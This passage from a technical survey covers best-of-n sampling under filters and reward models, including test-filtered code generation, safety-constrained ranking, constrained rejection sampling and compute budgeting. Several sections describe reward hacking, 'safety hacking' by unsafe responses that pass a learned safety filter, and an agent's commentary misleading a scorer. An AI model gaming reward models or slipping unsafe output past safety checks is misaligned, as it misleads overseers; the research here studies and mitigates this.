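Khalaf and colleagues, who also proposed Best-of-Poisson, leave the reward model alone and tune how hard the system selects on it. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores and finds the n at which one more candidate stops helping. With Q(u) again standing for the average true quality at score rank u, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du=0$$

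The factor 1 + n ln u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. This threshold separates out the top 6% of responses at n = 16 and the top 1.6% at n = 64. Increasing n makes responses above the threshold more likely to be selected and those below it less likely, so the best n is where the quality gained above the threshold balances the quality lost below it.

HedgeTune can also tune a softer rule that keeps n fixed and picks each candidate with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the candidate's score. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and at very large λ the rule is ordinary best-of-n.

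In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia-1.4B. They made the proxy agree with true quality except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. When only the top 5% were affected, the tuned soft rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from n = 50 onwards.

The next experiments used Pythia models with 44 million parameters as proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The evaluation covered 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. In the runs where true reward rose and then collapsed, tuning found the peak and the soft rule kept true reward there. In some runs the proxy disagreed with true quality from the start, and it was best to ignore the proxy and sample from the base model.

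True reward can change direction more than once as n grows, which makes the best n harder to find. A theorem by Khalaf and colleagues rules this out for any bounded true reward, but that is too broad. Suppose responses are good if their reward-model scores fall between the 50th and 95th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and bad otherwise. The chance of returning a good one is about 75% with 4 candidates, 4% with 64 and 95% with 30,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the reward-model score rises, which is probably common. A designer who sees true reward start to fall as n grows still can't be certain that it will keep falling.

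Tuning also needs true scores. If an expensive judge's scores can substitute for them, a one-off calibration is affordable. If the system filters first, the calibration sample should consist of responses that pass the filter, because unfiltered responses would give an estimate of Q(u) for the wrong population.

With limited data, the estimated best N may be wrong. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes a safer rule. For each candidate N, the designer computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base model, then picks the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, the designer uses N = 1.

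### Tests plus a learned scorer

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the fullest data on filtering candidates and then ranking them. They drew 128 programs per problem from Qwen 2.5 Coder models and removed those that failed the first few tests. A reward model trained to predict correctness then ranked the rest. They counted a program as correct if it passed the full test suite. They report accuracy for pools of 64 programs, calculated from the 128 they drew.

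The table gives their results for a generator with 7 billion parameters and a reward model with 1.5 billion. The majority-vote column shows results when the system returns the most common program among those left, so when tests are used, it shows the effect of filtering without the reward model. The "removed" column gives the share of generated text that the filter discarded, which should be close to the share of programs discarded.

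| Problems | Filter | Removed | Correct, majority vote | Correct, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | none | 0% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| CodeContests | 1 test | 89% | 15.7% | 16.9% |
| CodeContests | 10 tests | 93% | 17.1% | 18.1% |
| HumanEval | none | 0% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| HumanEval | 1 test | 8% | 87.6% | 86.0% |
| HumanEval | 10 tests | 19% | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| MBPP | none | 0% | 66.4% | 69.7% |
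| MBPP | 1 test | 23% | 76.1% | 77.0% |
| MBPP | 10 tests | 38% | 86.1% | 86.6% |

On CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, the filter contributed far more than the reward model. Running the full test suite on every program would have solved 20.7% of the problems. The reward model alone solved 6.3%, one test alone 15.7%, and ten tests with the reward model 18.1%.

On the contest problems, an average of 127 of the 128 programs per problem were distinct, so majority vote picks almost arbitrarily among the programs that survive filtering. This makes it a fair baseline for measuring what ranking adds. Once at least one test has run, ranking adds about 1 percentage point, but that gain is uncertain because the typical 95% confidence interval was about 1.5 points wide. On HumanEval, about 101 of the 128 programs were distinct, and repetition is evidence of correctness. Majority vote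 beat the reward model there at every level of filtering.

Orlanski and colleagues traced part of the filter's benefit to small bugs that the reward model missed. Programs that the reward model ranked in its top 16 but that failed a test often differed only slightly from correct ones, such as by using ordinary division instead of integer division. The two versions look almost identical as text, but a single test run distinguishes them. The filter therefore removes responses that the reward model overrates, which is the helpful case in the earlier discussion of errors among survivors.

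In their data, with a generator of 3 billion parameters, about 80% of the contest programs that passed one test were wrong, as were about 51% of those that passed ten. (They call this figure a false-positive rate, but the large share of programs removed implies that it is a percentage of the accepted programs.) The nine extra tests multiplied the odds that an accepted program was correct by 3.7, or about 1.16 per test. Which tests they chose made little difference. One would expect this if the wrong programs that pass one test tend to pass the others too.

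In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied repairs to real software. Their 32-billion-parameter model made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. At least one attempt succeeded on 64.4% of the issues, compared with 34.4% when the model made only one attempt.

| Selection from 26 attempts | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 43.7% |
| Learned scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Both | 51.0% |

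The generated tests and the scorer each closed about 30% of the gap between a single attempt and perfect selection. Together they closed 55%, because they fail in different ways. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished the leading correct patch from the leading incorrect one, so tests often ended in ties. The scorer breaks ties easily, but it relied heavily on the agent's commentary. When Jain and colleagues showed it only the final patch, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. An agent that writes "the fix works" after a failed repair can mislead such a scorer, but the comment doesn't affect test results.

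Unlike filtered best-of-n, the system applies the learned scorer before the tests. It keeps the patches with the highest learned scores, ranks those by how many tests they pass, and uses the learned score to break ties. Dropping the initial selection by score lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%. Jain and colleagues suggest that this selection limits the damage from "toxic" tests, which pass wrong patches and fail correct ones. Because the scorer always ranks all 26 patches, adding tests doesn't reduce the pressure on it as an initial filter would.

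More tests were also a better use of effort than more attempts. With 16 attempts, the result was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the model that writes the tests raised it to 49.3%.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) used a written checklist in place of the learned scorer and likewise found that a simple combination of tests and checklist could beat either alone.

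### Ranking under a safety limit

For safety, an answer key rarely exists, and the filter is usually a learned model that makes mistakes. Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for returning an unsafe response that passes this filter. Its probability is the chance that at least one unsafe response passes, multiplied by the chance that, if one does, an unsafe response outscores every safe one that passed.

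In their language-model experiments, the second quantity rose with N and drove the increase in safety hacking, as the tail-competition theory predicts when the unsafe group has the heavier upper tail.

Suppose 1% of the base model's responses are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe response. Their bounds show that filtered best-of-n then returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500, even though the safety model's average error could be tiny.

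Wachi and colleagues also analyse a softer selection rule, which draws a survivor at random with weights that rise with the reward score instead of always taking the top one. Let c be the share of survivors that are unsafe, and C the average of the squared ratio between a survivor's new probability and its probability in a random pick. The chance of returning an unsafe response is then at most

$$c+\sqrt{(C-1)\,c\,(1-c)}$$

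If c is 1% and the weights keep C at 2, the limit is 11% for any N. For best-of-m, C is m²/(2m − 1), which grows without bound as m increases. But keeping C small doesn't remove unsafe responses that passed the filter, and Wachi and colleagues warn that for some reward models, the softer rule isn't safer than best-of-n.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) limit average harm instead of rejecting individual responses. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, they give each response a reward r and a learned cost c for harmfulness, and rank all N candidates by r − λc, where λ sets the weight on harm. Raising λ always lowers the expected cost in their idealized model, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that just meets the limit. Best-of-N performed best among the methods they tested that leave the model's weights unchanged, and nearly as well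 as retraining.

This is the weighted sum from the discussion of gates, with a better way to choose the weight, so a high enough reward can still outweigh a high cost. The calculation of λ also assumes a fixed strength of selection, but best-of-N selects more strongly as N grows, so a λ that meets the limit for one pool size may not meet it for another.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) uses a stricter limit that every response should satisfy. It compares best-of-N with four other methods on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, using two 7-billion-parameter models. A response counts as safe if a learned cost model gives it a total cost of 10 or less. With the safer of the two models, the paper's own method, InferenceGuard, had the highest reward and no unsafe responses. But an unsafe response that fools the cost model would count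 as safe, so this kind of measurement can't detect safety hacking.

### The missing experiment

A literature search found no experiment in which researchers varied the number of checks, kept the survivor count m fixed and measured true quality. Such an experiment would show directly whether a reward model becomes easier to exploit when the m survivors have passed stricter checks and more samples are drawn to make up for the extra rejections.

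The closest experiment is by Orlanski and colleagues, who filtered programs with zero, one, three or ten tests and knew which programs were correct. With their 3-billion-parameter generator, the reward model's lead over majority vote on contest problems shrank from 3.9 percentage points with no tests to 1.7 with one, 1.5 with three and 0.9 with ten. This decline does not necessarily mean that the surviving programs are harder to rank.

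But the pool stayed at 64, so the number of survivors fell as well. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, where the share removed is known, about 7 responses survived one test and about 4 survived ten. In the normal model used earlier, the benefit of ranking would fall from 2.34 times its value per unit of spread with 64 responses to 1.35 times with 7 and 1.03 times with 4, even if the reward model were just as accurate on survivors.

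The share of survivors that were correct also rose, which left less room for any ranking method to improve the results. Ten tests removed every program on 12.6% of problems across the benchmarks, compared with 6.9% for one test. The lead could have shrunk because of any of these changes or because of larger errors among the survivors, and an experiment with a fixed pool can't separate these causes.

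## How can the sample budget be reduced or better spent?

Some methods produce the same number of passing responses, from the same filtered distribution, with fewer wasted draws. They reduce compute without changing the ranking pressure or the reward model's errors. Other methods save more compute by changing which responses pass the filter, and the reward model may be more or less reliable on the new ones.

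### Same survivors, fewer draws

A system can draw from a different model, called a proposal, that passes the checks more often. To keep the filtered distribution, it then has to correct for the switch. Let π(y) be the base model's probability for a response, q(y) the proposal's, and M the largest value of π(y)/q(y) over all passing responses. The system discards failures as before and keeps a passing response with probability π(y)/(M q(y)). Each draw then yields a given passing response with probability

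$$q(y)\times\frac{\pi(y)}{M\,q(y)}=\frac{\pi(y)}{M}$$

Rejection sampling can draw responses from a different model, called the proposal, and still produce the filtered distribution. It keeps each passing response with probability equal to the ratio of its base probability to its proposal probability, divided by M, the largest such ratio among passing responses. The chance of drawing and keeping a given response is then its base probability divided by M, so the survivors follow the filtered distribution. If a base model response passes the filter with probability p, each draw from the proposal yields p/M survivors on average. If p is 0.02 and the proposal makes every passing response at least 10 times as likely, M is at most 0.1 and the average wait falls from 50 draws to 5 or fewer. But if the proposal makes even one passing response less likely than the base model does, M exceeds 1 and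 the method needs more draws than plain filtering. For free text, M is usually impossible to calculate.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARS, a method that removes only failures from the base model's output, so passing responses keep their relative odds. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for some checks, such as valid JSON, a program can detect from the first few tokens that no continuation will pass. At every position in each response it generates, CARS records all the next tokens that would make failure certain and subtracts their probability from later draws. If the subtracted probability totals x, the acceptance rate rises from p to p/(1 − x).

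In writing test files for a database, an older method that recorded only the failures it had seen still rejected more than 99% of draws after 1,000 samples in some cases, which means more than 100 draws per accepted file. CARS rejected 70% to 95% after 100 samples, or about 3 to 20 draws per accepted file. Blocking invalid tokens at each step also avoids failures, but it distorts the relative probabilities of the valid outputs. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) found that test files made by blocking exercised fewer paths through the code.

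CARS doesn't help with checks that need the whole response. In the running example, it could remove every response that breaks the length limit or the format rule, which would raise the acceptance rate p from 0.252 to 0.35 and cut the average number of draws per accepted response from 4.0 to 2.9. The content filter and the factual judge would still reject the same share of the remaining responses.

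### Steering the generator

Many methods leave out the correction and accept some distortion. In GUARD, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, a copy of the language model learns to imitate the filtered distribution. The system samples from this copy and still discards anything that fails, because ordinary fine-tuning never lowers the probability of a forbidden token to exactly zero. If q is the copy, q_pass its output after filtering, and a its acceptance rate, then

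$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}}\,\|\,q)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{pass}}\,\|\,q_{\text{pass}})+\ln\frac1a$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training that shrinks the left side limits both the distortion and the number of draws. If the left side is 0.5 nats, at least 61% of draws pass and the distortion among survivors is at most 0.5 nats. For the base model at p = 0.02, the left side is 3.9 nats, all of it due to rejection.

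When the pass rate p is small, collecting enough passing responses for fine-tuning takes many samples. Kim and colleagues start with a prompt that states the constraint, which raises the pass rate immediately, and then train on fresh samples from a copy of the model as it improves. Prompting alone produced less varied responses than the filtered distribution.

A distortion that is small by this measure can still make the reward model much more likely to score a response it overrates. Suppose the copy returns one such response 10% of the time, the filtered distribution would return it once in a million, and the copy is otherwise accurate. The distortion is only 0.11 nats because the measure averages over the filtered distribution, where that response is very rare. Yet the chance that 16 survivors include it rises from about 1 in 60,000 to 81%. A designer who changes the proposal should therefore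 test the reward model again on the new survivors, even if m stays the same.

Jaiswal and Farooque measured how much computing time steering can save in image generation. Their base model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. They train a small network to estimate, from a half-finished picture, the chance that the finished one will pass, and at each step they adjust the picture to raise this chance. The rarest constraint they tested required an unusually large share of red pixels. The unguided model met it 1.7% of the time, so rejection sampling needed about 59 draws per accepted picture. With guidance, 95.5% to 99.0% of pictures passed, and each passing picture took 53 to 55 times less computing time. The saving was only three- to fourfold for two constraints that the base model already met 31% and 23% of the time.

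Guidance reproduces the filtered distribution only if the base model and the network's estimates are perfect and the guidance is applied at its theoretical strength. Jaiswal and Farooque used twice that strength in these comparisons. On the two more common constraints, the guided pictures were about as similar to real passing pictures as the rejection-sampled ones were, but stronger guidance reduces variety, which gives a reward model less to choose from. In their tests on molecules, raising the strength from 2 to 50 times the theoretical value increased the pass rate from 88.7% to 99.5% and cut the share of distinct molecules from 92.4% to 63.2%.

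### Checking before the response is finished

A system can apply the same idea to text by checking responses while the model is still writing them. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model that writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, where a string passes if it contains no c. For strings of 20 letters, filtering whole responses takes about 3,300 draws, or 66,500 letters, per survivor. Abandoning each draw at its first c cuts this to about 10,000 letters, and redrawing only the bad letter cuts it to 30.

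All three approaches produce the same distribution here, because every c-free beginning of a given length has the same chance of passing. Usually the chances differ, so the system has to weight each possible next step by the probability that a response continuing from it will pass. A trained model called a process verifier estimates these probabilities, and small errors in its estimates can build up.

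If the verifier overrates every beginning that ends in "a" by 10%, each letter is an "a" with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. Over 400 letters, this moves the average number of a's by about one standard deviation, and over 10,000 letters by nearly five, so the output hardly overlaps with the filtered distribution. Every string still passes, so the error can't be detected from the pass rate.

Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, sometimes erases the latest step instead of adding another. They choose the probabilities of adding and erasing so that, in the long run, finished responses appear in the right proportions even if the estimates for unfinished ones are wrong. VGB requires an accurate check on finished responses, and it uses extra computation because it also erases some good steps. In tests that included writing Python test cases, it followed the intended distribution more closely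 than simpler step-by-step methods.

A designer could also abandon unfinished drafts that have a low reward score. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) found that partial and full scores correlated at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64. Waiting for 64 tokens gave higher accuracy for less computation because fewer poor drafts got through. In filtered best-of-n, however, the reward model would then select among drafts before the checks ran, so the survivor count would understate the ranking pressure.

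### Requiring most checks instead of all

Accepting responses that fail at most one check can save many draws. With ten independent checks that each pass 80% of responses, this raises the acceptance rate from 11% to 38%, but 71% of the accepted responses have failed a check.

In the running example, accepting responses that fail at most one check raises the acceptance rate from 0.252 to 0.703 and cuts the average number of draws per accepted response from 4.0 to 1.4. But 36% of accepted responses have failed the factual-support judge, the strictest check and therefore the one responses fail most often. Ranking pressure in a pool of 64 also rises, from 1.80 to 2.82 nats, because about 45 responses survive the filter. Allowing a failure only on the length limit or the format rule is safer and still reduces the average to 2.9 draws.

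Relaxing the rule makes more sense when several judges assess the same quality, since requiring them all to agree rejects many good responses. Even so, a majority vote doesn't always beat a single judge. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* compared one verdict with a majority of nine, each from a judge picked at random from a set of eight. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted 25% fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. On MATH-500, it accepted 95.5% of correct answers, up from 93.1%, but also 53.4% of wrong ones, up from 50.7%, so the true-accept rate divided by the false-accept rate fell slightly. Voting reinforces mistakes that most judges make, and a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

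### Repairing failures and reusing successes

Repair can rescue a response with one small mistake, as it did for the missing imports in Ramesh and Huang's coding tests, but the second attempt may be no better than the first. *Arbitrage* (2025) examined a system in which a small model drafts each step of an argument and a larger one rewrites any step that scores below a threshold. When the larger model rewrote 70% of the steps, about 40% of all steps were rewritten without improvement, which is more than half of the rewrites. The paper's method instead estimates how much a rewrite would improve a step and calls the larger model only when the gain looks worthwhile.

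Responses repaired after failing a check aren't independent draws from the filtered distribution, so the earlier KL divergence formulas don't apply to them. A model that is told which check it failed may satisfy the check's wording without fixing the underlying fault, so a designer should measure false-accept rates separately for repaired responses.

Sequential reward filtering, which Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) propose in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, adds each response that scores above a threshold to the prompt so that the model can imitate it in later draws. It then returns the highest-scored response. Their theory treats the model as a mixture of answering styles. Suppose the best style accounts for 10% of the output and is five times as likely as the others to produce any given response that scores above the threshold. By Bayes' rule, one such response in the prompt raises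 the best style's share to 36%, and three raise it to 93%.

This method beat plain best-of-n with the same number of draws in tests with two small Qwen models on five mathematics and science benchmarks, although the simpler methods gradually caught up on three of the benchmarks at large budgets. With scores from 0 to 1, thresholds of 0.93 to 0.97 worked about equally well, while 0.90 let in too many poor examples and 0.99 let in too few to help.

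With this method, the draws are no longer independent, so the system can't generate them all at once. The method also lets the reward model influence what the base model writes. An overrated response that enters the prompt makes similar responses more likely, and there is no longer a guarantee that N draws make any response at most N times as likely. With a weaker reward model, accuracy fell slightly at large budgets, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to overoptimization. A designer could reuse responses that pass the checks instead of those with high scores, which would keep the reward model's errors out of the prompt but let in the checks' errors.

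### When to stop drawing

A fixed pool wastes draws on easy prompts. In the earlier mix, half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.004. A pool of 64 uses 64 draws on every prompt. Stopping at 16 survivors, with a cap of 96 draws, also uses 64 on average, because easy prompts take about 32 draws and hard ones nearly always reach the cap. This rule raises the chance of at least one survivor on a hard prompt from 23% to 32% and lowers ranking pressure on easy prompts from 2.48 to 1.84 nats. However, survivors on hard prompts are more likely to be false accepts.

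If the system returns a random survivor instead of ranking the survivors, it can stop sampling at the first one. In a simulation with measured pass rates on programming-contest problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found that stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget for about the same success rate. Spending the savings on problems that still had no survivor raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points on average.

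With ranking, the designer also wants to stop sampling before extra candidates do harm. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that works without knowing the correct answers. The system fits two normal distributions to the scores as they arrive and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct responses. If the other distribution is wider, the system puts the fitted means and spreads into the turnover formula and stops once it has drawn the number of responses the formula gives. It always draws at least 32, because the formula is unreliable for small pools.

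With the RAMO reward model, this improved accuracy and saved many draws on problems where reward hacking occurred. It didn't improve accuracy on problems where more samples kept helping. The rule can fail if the higher-scoring group is incorrect, but Yano and colleagues found that this was rare and added a safeguard against it.

The rule is harder to use after strict checks because few bad samples survive. In the running example, it takes about 127 draws to get 32 survivors. If 95% of them are good, fewer than two are bad, which is too few to fit a distribution. The formula can also put the turnover much too late. In the earlier example where half the survivors were good, accuracy peaked at about 15 survivors, but the formula would have given a limit of 259.

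### Selecting less aggressively

Another option is to keep drawing but limit how strongly the score affects the choice. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the soft rule that HedgeTune tunes, which gives a response with score r a weight of e^(r/T), where the temperature T is 1/λ. As n grows, the output approaches a fixed target, the base model's distribution reweighted by e^(r/T). For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the target from the actual output is at most

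$$\frac1n\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2T}\right)$$

At T = 0.5, the bound is 0.09 nats with 16 responses and 0.02 nats with 64. At T = 0.1 with 64 responses, it is 86 nats, so it is useless when T is small and the rule behaves almost like plain best-of-n.

In a filtered pool, the number of survivors, m, replaces n, and the filtered distribution replaces the base model. No survivor can have more than e^(1/T) times the weight of another, so the soft rule makes no response more than e^(1/T) times as likely as a random pick would. At T = 0.5 that limit is 7.4 times, and ranking pressure can't exceed 2 nats however many responses survive. Extra samples bring the output closer to the target without raising the limit on selection. But when the reward model is right, the soft rule sometimes doesn't pick the best survivor.

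Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, study pass-or-fail selection with a coverage constraint. For each returned response, they divide its new probability by its base probability, and they require the average of these ratios to stay at or below a chosen limit β. Suppose a check accepts 20% of responses and β is 2. Always returning a passing response would give a ratio of 5. The most the constraint allows is to return a passing response 60% of the time:

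$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.2}+\frac{0.4^2}{0.8}=2$$

In this setting, best-of-N returns a passing response if it finds one and a failing response otherwise. Its pass rate is 59% with four draws and 67% with five, so it exceeds the 60% limit at five. Batched rejection sampling sets one draw aside and goes through the rest in order. It always accepts a passing response, accepts a failing one with probability 1/6, and returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns the draw it set aside. Its pass rate approaches 60% as the batch grows but never exceeds it, so it stays within the limit at every batch size.

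It does so by deliberately returning some failures, so it can't be used for mandatory checks. If every returned response must pass, the average ratio can't be lower than 1/p. A designer could still use the method after the mandatory checks, for a quality that is desirable but not essential.

### More samples or better checking?

Drawing more samples raises the chance that at least one passes the filter, but it can't make the samples that pass on a given prompt more reliable. More checking can improve their reliability, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* describes a planner, SPLIT, that estimates both effects from a small labelled pilot and chooses the combination with the highest predicted success rate.

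In one of SPLIT's allocations, the budget for each MATH problem is 4 units. A response from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model uses 1 unit, one from the 70-billion-parameter version uses about 8, and each call to a simulated verifier uses 0.25. A single response from the large model exceeds the budget, so a rule that always used the strongest model would return nothing. The small model can produce three responses with one verifier call each, for a total of 3.75 units, but only two with three calls each. SPLIT chooses three responses and solves 36% of the problems.

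When the checker is a real judge and each call uses as much of the budget as generating a response, a budget of 64 allows 32 responses with one call each, or 6 responses with nine calls each. The table shows how far each approach fell short of the best allocation in hindsight, in percentage points averaged over a range of budgets.

| Approach | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One judge call per response | 0.10 | 2.58 |
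| Nine judge calls per response | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| SPLIT | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Extra judge calls are nearly useless on MATH-500, where the judges share their mistakes. They are worth making on GPQA, but at nine calls per response the budget covers too few responses.

The best strictness also depends on the number of samples. For software repairs with one attempt, accepting only patches that a judge rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct patches and the system had nothing else to return. SPLIT used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. The pilot should also test whether ranking is worthwhile. Picking the response with the highest combined verifier score solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, it solved only about 43%, while a single judge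 call reached 46% to 49%.

A system can save resources by using its most demanding checker on only some responses. In *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026), a less demanding verifier scores each response first. It accepts high-scoring responses, rejects low-scoring ones, and passes uncertain cases to aSecond checker whose verdict counts as the truth. This goes further than just running the less demanding checks first, because a response can be accepted without the second check. The system also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the second checker so that it can correct its thresholds, and it learns which of two verifiers to use for the first check.

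On MATH problems, the system cost an average of 31% as much per response as the expensive checker, which it used for about 20% of responses. It accepted 81% of correct responses and 16% of incorrect ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that a response was correct by 4.9. When each of the two cheap verifiers was used alone and could still pass responses to the expensive checker, the cost was higher and the odds were multiplied by only 1.2 and 1.6. Part of the improvement probably came from the system also counting how many of the other responses to the same problem gave the same answer.
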